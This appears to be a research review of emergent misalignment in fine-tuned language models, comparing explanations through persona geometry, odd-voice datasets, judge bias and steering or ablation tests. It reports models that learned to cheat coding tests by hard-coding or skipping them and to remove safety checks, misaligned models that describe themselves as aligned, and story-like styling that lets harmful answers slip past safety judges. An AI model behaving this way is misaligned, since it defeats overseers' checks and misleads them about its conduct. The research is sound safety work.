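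Many open-weight models show no broad effect from insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 of these models on secure and on insecure code, twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one. If the training may have had no broad effect on a model, a low score for the harmful assistant is hard to interpret, so the experiment needs a dataset known to misalign that model. In the same paper's replication with GPT-4o, insecure code raised the score for deception by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on a general test of alignment. This suggests that the model learned something about concealment, which is easy to do in the assistant's ordinary voice.

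Nadaf did not find the expected ordering in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Judges scored 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on educational code, so the harmless version looked slightly worse. Each rate comes from 400 answers to only eight questions, so a 5% rate is about 20 misaligned answers. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that educational code is worse, but it shows that the contrast isn't reliable in this model.

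Model size may be the reason. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code, the 7B and 14B versions gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time, while the 32B version reached 10.4% in one setting.

Nadaf did find a small effect of intent in the training process itself. He calculated how the first training step on each dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. Insecure code raised this preference more than educational code did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and a first step on ordinary chat raised the preference more than insecure code did. Only the paired comparison is informative here, and the effect it shows did not carry over into the model's answers.

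Bad content seems to do more damage in the assistant's turn than elsewhere. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. If moving towards a character unlike the assistant were enough to misalign a model, the villain stories should have worked at least as well. However, the stories also look less like the test questions than the question-and-answer data does, and Li and colleagues found that training has less effect on prompts that differ from the training data.

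### Obvious and subtle bad advice

Subtly wrong advice is closer to the assistant's normal voice than absurd advice. Wang and colleagues compared the two in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and had GPT-4o write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to notice.

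Training on subtly wrong advice made GPT-4o slightly more misaligned on average than training on obviously wrong advice. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the judge classed as incoherent, so we can't safely conclude that subtle harm is worse. But the result shows that a model can become broadly misaligned without any training on cartoonish answers, which is a problem for the distance reading.

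Obviously wrong advice tended to activate two internal features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. The toxic persona feature also became more active after training on subtly wrong health advice. The valence reading predicts this increase. The distance reading can explain it only if the model changed its voice on the test questions, which nobody seems to have checked.

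Drake and Eberstadt also compared four kinds of harm. They rated how explicitly harmful each training set was, trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on it, and then measured the model's misalignment.

| Training data | Explicitness of harm (rating) | Misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
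| Reckless sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Among the three kinds of advice, misalignment in these models fell as the harm became more blatant. The datasets also differ in subject, and each result comes from one run per model, so the ordering may not hold elsewhere.

Models that learned to cheat on coding tests are the clearest example of a raised projection without openly villainous behavior. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding tests. They also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

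The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in an honest control, though less active than in models trained on bad advice. This fits the valence reading better than the others, since the feature's activity rose in a model with no visible sign of a new character. However, this result covers only one feature in one model, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the model's distance from its default persona.

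### Movement back towards the base model

Fine-tuning can also move a model away from its trained state by undoing some of its assistant training, without giving it a new character. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether this loss, which they call erosion, explains emergent misalignment. They compared it with amplification, a shift towards a misaligned persona, by placing each fine-tuned model on a plane with two axes.

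The alignment axis is the mean activation of the assistant-trained model minus that of the base model, which has had no assistant training. The persona axis is the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones. Each fine-tuned model's shift is its mean activation minus that of the model it started as, and the cosine of this shift was taken with each axis. A negative cosine with the alignment axis means the model moved back towards the base model, and a positive cosine with the persona axis means it moved towards the misaligned persona. The two axes were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04.

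The assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B was trained on either insecure or secure code, using full fine-tuning or low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

| Training data | Method | Movement towards the base model (activation units) | Cosine with the persona axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Low-rank | 58.8 | +0.11 |
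| Secure code | Low-rank | 62.2 | 0.00 |
| Insecure code | Full | 123.1 | −0.10 |
| Secure code | Full | 117.2 | −0.05 |

All four models moved back towards the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80 on the alignment axis. Only low-rank training on insecure code moved the model towards the misaligned persona. The base model moved the same way after the same training, with a cosine of +0.15. The gap between the two fully fine-tuned models is probably noise, since they averaged −0.073 and −0.065 over four training runs.

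The models' behaviour tracked their shift along the persona axis. Low-rank training on insecure code gave 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.3%, although full fine-tuning moved the model about twice as far towards the base model. Yet the persona axis accounted for only 1.3% of the squared length of the misaligned model's shift (the squared cosine), compared with 56% for the alignment axis.

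Drake and Eberstadt built the persona axis from the misaligned low-rank models, which favours a positive score for those models, although the contrast between insecure and secure code held in all five training runs. They also trained every model on plain text without the usual chat markers, which may have caused some of the movement towards the base model.

The plane provides good evidence that erosion alone is not enough to cause misalignment, at least in this model. It is much weaker evidence about the distance reading, because moving back toward the base model is different from moving toward another character. A base model has no default persona and will continue text in any voice. A model could lose half of its assistant training without becoming more like a ship's cook, or come to closely resemble one while keeping all of that training.

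The persona axis doesn't separate moral valence from distance to the assistant persona, since misaligned answers can differ from aligned ones in voice as well as in morals. Measuring distance separately requires a third axis, from the good assistant to kind characters who are not the assistant. If the misaligned model also moved along that axis and the secure-code model did not, part of the amplification would reflect distance from the assistant persona.

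### Whether the assistant shifts more than other characters

Preliminary measurements from August 2026 come closer to this comparison. The researchers wanted to separate two possible causes of emergent misalignment. One is persona corruption, where every character the model plays behaves worse. The other is role miscasting, where the model falls into a bad character in more situations. The researchers studied several model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with three to five fine-tuned versions in each. The models played between 48 and 200 roles, depending on the family, and the researchers compared each role's mean activation before and after fine-tuning.

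Fine-tuning moved all the roles in roughly the same direction. This common shift also appeared in a control model that stayed aligned, so it isn't a sign of corruption by itself. The researchers then subtracted the typical role's shift from the assistant's. If a typical role moved 2 units away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis and the assistant moved 5, the assistant's excess was 3. In every family, models with a larger excess had higher misalignment rates.

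This result doesn't clearly support the distance reading, because the Assistant Axis is partly aligned with badness. An assistant that became malicious but kept its voice would also move along the axis and show an excess. The sample is small, too. Only the Qwen family had enough models for a meaningful significance test, and no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests across all the geometric measures.

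The researchers also tried steering. Subtracting the common shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen family but failed in Llama, where that shift did not line up with the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Subtracting the assistant's own excess also reduced misalignment, but less. The larger effect of subtracting the common shift suggests corruption. But corruption should also make the most misaligned models behave worst in their other roles, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two, so both causes remain possible.

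### How misaligned models describe themselves

When Weckauff and colleagues offered harmful models a choice between two AI systems, the insecure-code, security and legal models still described themselves as aligned, but the financial, medical and sports models did not.

A second test gave the same split. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an opposite answer and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The financial model chose its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The pattern was the same but weaker in Llama 3.1 70B.

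The models that identify as aligned are the closest existing match to the harmful assistant, at least in how they describe themselves. The match is imperfect because they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original model. A researcher who only asked the models to choose between two descriptions would miss this change.

If the misbehaviour direction depends on a model's self-concept, the two groups should represent harm differently. Weckauff and colleagues found a direction for harm in each model by subtracting its mean activation on harmless answers from its mean on harmful ones. The medical model's direction had cosines of 0.70–0.72 with those of the legal and security models. The cosines among the three advice models that identify as misaligned were similar, at 0.65–0.81.

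This similarity favours the valence reading, but the test questions may explain some of it. All the models answered the same 350 questions. If the same questions tended to draw harmful answers from each model, the directions would all reflect the subject matter of those questions. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same question would remove this problem.

Within each model, the direction for harm was nearly orthogonal to the direction for the model describing itself as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the model encodes harm and self-description independently, which would explain how it can do harm and still call itself aligned. However, they took the harm direction from answers to open questions and the self-description direction from self-ratings and similar tasks, so the difference in tasks may also have contributed to the separation. In either case, asking a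 model whether it is aligned is a poor way to test its alignment.

### Persona-model collapse

The valence and distance readings both assume that a misaligned model still represents its characters clearly. Costa and Vicente propose persona-model collapse, in which the model's concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and "misaligned" blur together. If so, an assistant that gives harmful advice in its usual voice may be a poorly defined character rather than a bad one.

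Costa and Vicente had models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each one, rating every item from 0 to 5. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The consistency of each character's repeated answers, on their measure, also fell by an average of 75% across four model families after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Most of this loss therefore comes with fine-tuning on code of any kind, and only the remainder can help explain misalignment.

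The damage was not a general loss of ability. None of the models became detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 questions that required looking up numbers in a table correctly.

The activations show a smaller effect. Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B descriptions of 1,000 different characters and calculated the participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions) of the resulting activations. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point. Moving every character's activations by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift towards a darker persona cannot explain the drop.

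The questionnaire results are also a reason to doubt that these models have become villains. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. But most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated all the moral values highly. This fits a collapsed persona, but it would also fit an assistant that claims good values and acts badly, much like the models that harm users and identify as aligned.

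Other results are harder to reconcile with collapse. After training on insecure code, the gaps between the characters' average ratings grew by 70% on average, although collapse should make characters harder to distinguish. Costa and Vicente point out that extreme answers can produce this effect. For example, two characters who would have answered 2 and 3 may now answer 0 and 5. The August 2026 measurements also showed that characters occupied more dimensions after every fine-tune, harmful or not. Those researchers measured a different layer while the models were playing their roles, so their finding and the evidence for collapse may both be right, but collapse evidently does not always follow harmful training.

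Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and a shift towards a darker persona can occur together. An experiment can separate the two by measuring the assistant, the kind cook and the cruel cook before and after fine-tuning. In the toy model, where the first coordinate is badness and the second is distance from the assistant persona, they start at (0, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). If harmful training makes the assistant bad without changing its voice, the assistant moves to (5, 0) and the cooks stay where they are. If the training only takes the assistant out of its persona, it moves to (0, 5). Under collapse, all three move towards one another, and repeated answers from each become more scattered than after training on matched secure code.

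## Testing odd personas with no moral charge

The remaining cell of the design is the neutral outsider, a character who is plainly not the assistant and is neither good nor bad. Researchers have already fine-tuned models on several kinds of odd but harmless text, and some of those models became misaligned. Most of this evidence for the distance reading is weaker than it seems, because the odd text usually implied something about the speaker's morals and the judge models gave lower scores to some harmless answers for their style.

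### What counts as neutral

A neutral answer is accurate, harmless and neither warm nor hostile, and a reader can tell at once that the default assistant didn't write it. For example, if a user asks how long to hard-boil an egg, the neutral ship's cook might say ten minutes, about as long as the sea takes to climb one step of the harbour wall. The advice is sound, and the remark about the sea is neither kind nor unkind.

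The speaker has to be neutral too, which is harder to arrange because content with no moral charge may be typical of people with strong views. The Hitler fine-tune showed that a model can infer a whole character from harmless facts, and other datasets from Betley and colleagues show how little information this requires. A model they fine-tuned to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, fine-tuned to name only Israeli dishes, gave partisan answers to political questions.

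A researcher can check whether an odd persona is morally neutral by showing some of the training answers to raters who don't know the purpose of the study, and asking how the speaker would treat a waiter or respond to an inconvenient rule. If the raters expect worse behaviour than average, the persona isn't neutral. It also helps to ask the original model the same question, because fine-tuning will draw on the model's associations rather than the raters'.

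### Accurate answers with swearing

In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, Hunter (2025) tried to change only a model's style. Llama 3.1 8B answered requests for information about random Wikipedia topics, and another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models then checked each rewrite and rejected any that insulted the reader or added speculation. Hunter fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 2,000 rewrites that passed and trained a comparison model on the original answers.

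Hunter tested both models on the open questions from the insecure-code study. The profane model swore at users and was often rude. When offered a wish, it sometimes asked for a body so it could see things it had read about. As ruler of the world, it proposed a global minimum wage and a ban on most fossil fuels. Hunter read the 75 answers that the judge model had rated most misaligned and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were selfish but not malicious. The comparison model gave no malicious answers. Hunter concluded that the profane model behaved like a person who swears a lot, unlike the cartoonish villains that other harmful datasets can produce.

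The 10 malicious answers don't give a misalignment rate, because Hunter read only the answers with the worst scores. They do suggest that the swearing did some harm, and a supporter of the distance reading could cite them. But the fine-tuned model insulted people even though filters had removed insults from its training data, so it had probably learned a contemptuous character as well as a vocabulary. Hunter also reports that ordinary models show some misalignment when a prompt makes them swear, so the association between swearing and misalignment seems to predate the fine-tuning. The profane persona therefore belongs between the neutral outsider and the cruel one.

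### Unpopular tastes

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in subjects such as art, music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers to the insecure-code study's questions 15.9% of the time. A control model that expressed popular tastes just as forcefully did so notably less often. The difference remained when Woodruff made the training answers longer and milder, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

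The control is evidence against a simple distance account. The default assistant seldom claims personal tastes of any kind, so both models had departed from the assistant's usual manner, but the one with popular tastes behaved better. Distance could still explain the result if unpopular tastes are much further from the assistant than popular ones, which Woodruff didn't measure.

The tastes were also not chosen at random, and may be ones that models already associate with bad characters. Woodruff had noticed that models trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking tended to like unpopular art and music. The dataset started from preferences of this kind, and Claude generated more. An existing association with bad characters would also explain why Li and colleagues found that the dataset's direction closely matched the one for bad medical advice.

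Readers of Woodruff's post suggested two ways to separate oddity from vice. The first is to vary the attitude, since someone who names a despised band with a smirk is trying to provoke, while someone who names it with embarrassment simply likes the band. If only the smirking version misaligns the model, the cause is provocation. The second is to test unpopular but well-meant opinions, such as that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model that has become contrarian should keep such opinions, while one that has become malicious should drop them.

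### Scatological answers and contemplative ones

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct answers with a scatological theme, written by Claude. In one, the assistant suggests manure to a farmer who wants better crops. After fine-tuning, the model sometimes said that it wanted to hack into government systems or encouraged users to mix household cleaning products. Such answers were rare in 200 samples for each of eight questions, but more common than in the original model or in a control trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions.

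However, the control had less to learn. Bostock compared the training loss, which is higher when the model assigns the training text a lower probability. The loss began at about 6 nats for the scatological answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and fell to about 1 for both. At 6 nats, the model gives a typical token a probability of about 0.25%, compared with 5% at 3 nats. The scatological data therefore changed the model more, and the size of the change may have mattered as much as the subject.

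A follow-up suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) describes a rewrite of the same answers in the language of contemplative traditions that deny separation between self and world. The starting loss was about 7 nats, so this text was even less probable under the model, yet fine-tuning on it did less harm. High harm scores appeared on only two of the eight questions. In a further version with no scatological content, the most harmful answer scored 15 out of 100.

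This is evidence against the distance reading, though the contemplative persona isn't neutral either. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it answered that all power is an illusion, which suggests a character with no wish to dominate anyone. A reader also objected that the training answers were unhelpful, and a judge has little to mark down when a model tells everyone to "just be."

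Another reader, commenting on Bostock's post, proposed an explanation that combines distance with valence. Like the Bayesian account of the Hitler fine-tune, it treats the training answers as evidence about who is speaking. The speaker is clearly not a normal chatbot, and the smallest change that explains the answers is a switch to a familiar character, the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people try to bring out with jailbreaks. On this account, the harm comes from the nearest character that fits the answers, not from distance itself. An odd voice that suggests a harmless speaker, such as a meditation teacher, should then do little damage, and the contemplative rewrite did little.

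### Bird names, typography and dialect

Outdated bird names have the most neutral content of these datasets. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the nineteenth century. The fine-tuned model said that the United States has 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Betley and colleagues suggest that its new persona may be a set of characters who share only their century, rather than a single character.

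As with the historical figures, though, any misalignment may come from the morals of the period. In a comment on *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026), Betley wrote that the bird-name model shows plenty of misalignment. One of the eight standard questions is about the model's views on women and men. A character who always gave an offensive period answer to that question, and harmless answers to the other seven, would have a misalignment rate of 12.5% without wanting to hurt anyone. The bird-name result shows that neutral data can produce an outsider, but it doesn't yet favour the distance reading.

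Hao and Andrews changed only the typography. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 16,000 chat replies, and trained other versions on the same replies in capitals, in lower case or without punctuation. None of these other versions was significantly more misaligned than the model trained on the original replies. This is only weak evidence that an unusual surface style doesn't cause misalignment, because some of the original replies were themselves poorly aligned. Hao and Andrews draw no strong conclusion. Capital letters may also be too slight a change to suggest a different character.

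A dialect changes the voice more thoroughly. Hunter fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers about Wikipedia topics, this time in African American Vernacular English. In a later analysis, Hunter lists this model among the aligned ones and uses it as a control. The valence and gate readings both predict that it would stay aligned, since a dialect implies nothing about a speaker's morals. But Hunter gives no misalignment rate and the model has no distance score, so its listing as aligned is only weak evidence.

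A proper dialect test would also vary the user's dialect. *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025) examines whether misalignment learned in one dialect weakens when the user writes in another. If it does, a dialect-speaking model could appear safe only because all the test questions were in standard English.

### When the judge marks the style

In an early trial of 200 answers, Hunter's judge scored a vulgar but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. Hunter switched to another judge model and told it to ignore profanity and tone and rate only the substance. A check on 500 rows of training data showed that this reduced the bias, but some remained, especially against gruff or sassy answers. Of the 75 answers with the worst scores, 63 were neither malicious nor selfish.

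Style can also hide harm from safety judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. A human annotator who couldn't see the original labels agreed with 99–100% of them, so the rewriting had hardly changed which answers were harmful. But when the answers read like stories, one widely used safety judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and a second missed 70%, up from 50%. A persona that tells stories could therefore seem safer than it is.

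Some judges may reward the assistant's own habits. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests whether safety evaluators respond to apologies, citations and offers to help with something else, all common in safe replies. A judge that gives credit for these is partly measuring closeness to the assistant, and will give almost any persona unlike the assistant a worse score. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that moderation systems both raise false alarms and miss harm because they go by a message's vocabulary and form instead of what it does. It tested five systems in eleven languages, and the systems were less accurate than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations.

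How reliable LLM judges are also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges were unreliable at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting violence. In the crossed design, such judges would tend to miss the harmful assistant and catch the cruel outsider, which would make distance look more important than it is.

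Even the scoring rule can change the result. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated the aesthetic and scatological experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with 5,000 and 200 training examples, and scored the same answers in several ways.

| Judge and scoring rule | Misaligned, unpopular tastes | Misaligned, scatological answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, borderline scores excluded | 3.72% | 3.15% |
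| GPT-4o mini, borderline scores included | 9.62% | 6.78% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5 mini, borderline scores excluded | 8.02% | 5.18% |
| GPT-5 mini, borderline scores included | 12.87% | 7.18% |

Judges often give round numbers such as 30, the usual cut-off for misalignment, so it matters how borderline scores are counted. An average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, rarely lands exactly on the cut-off. Under that rule, 54 of the 918 coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, and 47 of 1,039 after scatological training. In a comment on Bostock's post, Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, noted that harmless fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions. The odd datasets seem to add only a few percentage points in this model.

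### Scoring harm and style separately

A judge that is biased by style can make a distance effect appear where none exists. Suppose a profane model and a plain model each give harmful answers 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those answers from either model. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the profane model's harmless answers and 1% of the plain model's, the measured rates of harm will be 11.6% and 2.8%, a gap of almost nine points between two equally harmful models.

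The first fix is to replace the single alignment score with several. EMERGE, a benchmark from Domingues and colleagues, rates eight behaviours separately, including deception, dangerous content and abusive language. It also reports coherence, refusals and general ability. Two judges from different model families score every answer. With separate scores, an insult counts as abuse and doesn't raise the score for dangerous advice. A study of odd personas should add a rating for style, so that readers can see whether the harm scores rise with the style score.

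Hao and Andrews tried a simpler method. They described the fine-tuning data to the judge and instructed it to discount answers that merely carried the training material into unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on fiction had answered a serious question about scuba diving as if it were writing a story. The instructions lowered the misalignment rates overall. But a judge given this description is no longer blind to how the model was trained, and it may misclassify real harm as a quirk of the data.

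Whichever rubric they use, researchers should validate the judge on matched sets. For each test question, they write a harmful and a harmless answer, each in both the plain voice and the odd one. Human raters, who each see only one version, rate its harm, and the researchers keep the sets in which the voice doesn't change the ratings. The judge should then give each answer the same harm score in both voices. Researchers should publish the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate for each voice, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a large bias against one of them.

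If some bias remains, these error rates can correct the result:

h = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here h is the true share of harmful answers, m is the share the judge flags, f is the judge's false-alarm rate in that voice, and s is the share of harmful answers it catches. For the profane model, (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives 0.02, the correct rate. The correction is fragile when harm is rare. Estimating f as 11% instead of 10% lowers the result from 2% to 0.8%, and even with 400 harmless profane answers, the estimate of f has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. It is better to reduce the judge's bias first and use the formula only for what is left.

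People should also read a random sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. Reading only the worst-rated answers, as Hunter did, exposes false alarms but not harm that the judge missed.

### Two directions at about 100 degrees

Hunter's later analysis compared steering directions from six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One research group had trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, another researcher had trained a second medical model, and Hunter had trained the profane model and another on malicious data. The directions formed three clusters: the two medical directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, the financial and sports directions, with 0.75, and the profane and malicious directions, with 0.41.

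The angle between the average medical direction and the average of the profane and malicious directions was 100.2 degrees, a cosine of about −0.18. Hunter concludes that there are several independent kinds of misalignment.

If this geometry is right, it fits neither the valence reading nor the distance reading well. If the medical direction measured distance from the assistant, profane training should have moved the model along it, but the profane and medical directions had a cosine of −0.24, so the model moved slightly the opposite way. The valence reading predicts a clearly positive cosine between the malicious and medical directions, because both models had learned to do harm, but the cosine was −0.08.

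The clusters partly coincide with who trained the models. Hunter trained both models in the profane and malicious cluster and none of the others, so those two may be similar because of how they were trained. The directions from Hunter's models also had an average similarity of 0.15 to the base model's representations, compared with 0.61 for directions from the group that trained the financial and sports models. Training method can't explain all of the clustering, because the two medical models came from different researchers and still matched closely.

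The gap between the medical cluster and the financial and sports cluster is also surprising, because the same group trained a model in each cluster, and Nadaf found that these three kinds of advice shift Qwen2.5-14B in almost the same direction. The models differ, and the measurements may differ too. Hunter took each direction from the layer where it worked best, and that layer varied slightly between models. Hunter adds in *Megasilverfist's Shortform*, a page of research notes under Hunter's username, that every direction except the medical one came from a single training run. Hunter describes the analysis as a late draft.

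A fairer comparison would use the same training method and layer for every dataset, with several runs on each. The cosine between runs on the same dataset would show how much similarity to expect when runs differ only by chance.

### A clean neutral arm

A clean experiment would start with several dozen odd voices, since any single one may have unforeseen associations. Besides the cook with his tides, the set could include a clockmaker who gives every quantity in ticks, or a speaker who always lists things in alphabetical order. Each voice would answer the same few hundred questions, and a person would check that the answers are correct and as useful as the assistant's. Before training, the experimenters would drop any voice that raters or the original model associate with bad behaviour.

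Each voice needs three fine-tuned models:

1. A neutral model, trained on the odd answers.
2. A contemptuous model, trained on the same answers in the same voice, with added scorn for the user.
3. A plain control, trained on the assistant's own answers to the same questions.

The contemptuous model shows the effect of adding a little rudeness while keeping the oddity the same. The plain control will have a lower starting loss, as Bostock's did, so the researcher should also compare neutral voices with different starting losses. If the distance reading is right, the projection on the misbehaviour direction should rise steadily as the voices get further from the assistant. If the valence reading is right, the projection should stay roughly flat across the neutral voices and rise for the contemptuous ones.

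The neutral voices should also be about as far from the assistant as the kind and cruel outsiders in the same study are. Otherwise a low projection might mean only that the voices weren't odd enough.

The eight standard open-ended questions are too few to show that a neutral model has stayed aligned. Domingues and colleagues scored models on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Averaged over eight models, those fine-tuned on bad mathematics answers scored 0 for misalignment on those questions but 0.31 for deception.

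## Steering and removing one direction at a time

A projection shows where a model's activations lie, but not what makes the model misbehave. If harmful training makes a model both crueller and less like the assistant, both projections will rise, and either change could cause the harm. The larger change isn't always the more important one. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on insecure code, the ones that moved furthest back towards the base model almost never misbehaved. Nadaf tried to rank training sets by a geometric score computed on the original model, but the sets that cause the most misalignment scored no higher than educational code.

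To find the cause, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) treats a shift in a feature's activity only as a reason to test that feature. The feature passes only if adding it makes the ordinary model misbehave, which the paper calls induction, and subtracting it makes a misaligned model behave better, which it calls repair. A study of valence and distance needs both tests for each factor, with the other factor held constant.

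### The procedure

Steering along a valence direction usually moves the model along the distance direction too, because the two overlap. If their cosine is 0.565, adding 4 units of badness also moves the activations about 2.3 units away from the assistant. *PERSONA* (2026) found a similar side effect with its directions for nervousness and carelessness, which had a correlation of 0.601. Steering a model towards nervousness also affected its carelessness, though by less. In a study of valence and distance, movement along the distance direction could explain an effect that seems to come from valence, so the researcher has to remove the overlap first.

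The full procedure has five steps:

1. Orthogonalise the valence and distance directions in both orders, to get two remainders of equal length.
2. Add each remainder to the activations of the ordinary assistant at several doses, first separately and then together.
3. Subtract each remainder from the activations of a misaligned model.
4. Repeat every condition with random directions of the same length, at the same layers.
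5. Score each answer separately for harm, oddity and coherence.

When the valence and distance directions overlap by 0.565, one unit along the cleaned valence direction moves the valence projection by 0.83 and leaves the distance projection unchanged. One unit along the cleaned distance direction moves the distance projection by 0.83 and leaves the valence projection unchanged, so steps of equal size along the two are comparable. This holds exactly only at the layer where the researcher steers. Later layers may turn a change in valence into a change in distance, so it is worth measuring both projections again near the end of the model.

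*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tried the same technique on another pair of traits that are hard to separate, a model's tendency to give way without good reason and its willingness to change its mind when it should. The paper describes this work as preliminary, and it used only multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge. A study of valence and distance will need a judge, because emergent misalignment appears mainly in free text.

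Dose is usually measured as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the steered layer. Vetter and colleagues chose the dose that gave the highest misalignment rate while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%. This is a reasonable way to test whether a feature can cause harm. The whole dose-response curve is more informative for comparing two directions, because each may work best at a different dose.

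The controls have to match the real directions in length. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) rescales its modified steering vectors at each layer to the length of the vector they replace, so that a difference in length can't explain a stronger effect. A direction for unpleasantness is a useful extra control. Drake and Eberstadt took a misaligned-persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 3.55% of the time with this direction, compared with 0.38% with a sentiment direction of the same length and 0.90% with a random one. The effect is small, but general negativity doesn't explain it.

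### What each reading predicts

The predictions below assume that whatever a direction encodes also influences behaviour. "Badness" and "distance" refer to the cleaned directions.

| Intervention | Valence reading | Distance reading | Gate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add badness to the assistant | Harm rises | No change in harm | Little harm |
| Add distance to the assistant | Oddity only | Harm and oddity rise | Mostly oddity |
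| Add both | Same harm as badness alone | Same harm as distance alone | Much more harm than either alone |
| Subtract badness from a misaligned model | Harm falls | No change in harm | Harm falls |
| Subtract distance from a misaligned model | Harm remains | Harm falls | Harm falls |

If the gate reading is right, removing either the badness or the distance should stop the harm, but adding only one of them should cause little harm. So repair tests are poor at distinguishing the gate reading from its rivals, and induction tests are much better.

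Suppose the ordinary model gives harmful answers 1% of the time. Adding badness raises this to 3%, adding distance raises it to 4%, and adding both raises it to 40%. The two separate effects add up to 5 percentage points, but the joint effect is 39 points, so most of the harm comes from the combination. If badness alone had produced 40% and adding distance had changed nothing, the result would have supported the valence reading.

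### Removing the persona subspace during training

Nadaf has run the most informative removal test so far. He had extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with his identical-text method, and he used up to four of them at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and, at every training step, subtracted the activations' projections onto those directions, so later layers never received that part of the signal. He stopped the subtraction before testing, so the results reflect what the model had learned without those directions.

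| Removed during training | Misaligned share of judged answers | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 2,100 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 27.5% | 2,100 |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 2,100 |
| Persona subspace without the assistant direction | 0.0% | 700 |

The rates are averages over 83 groups of prompts. Removing the persona subspace eliminated misaligned answers in every group, and average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so the model had not become incoherent. After a second pass over the training data, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% when nothing was removed. With reckless sports advice as the training data, the rates were 0.0% with the subspace removed and 25.9% without removal.

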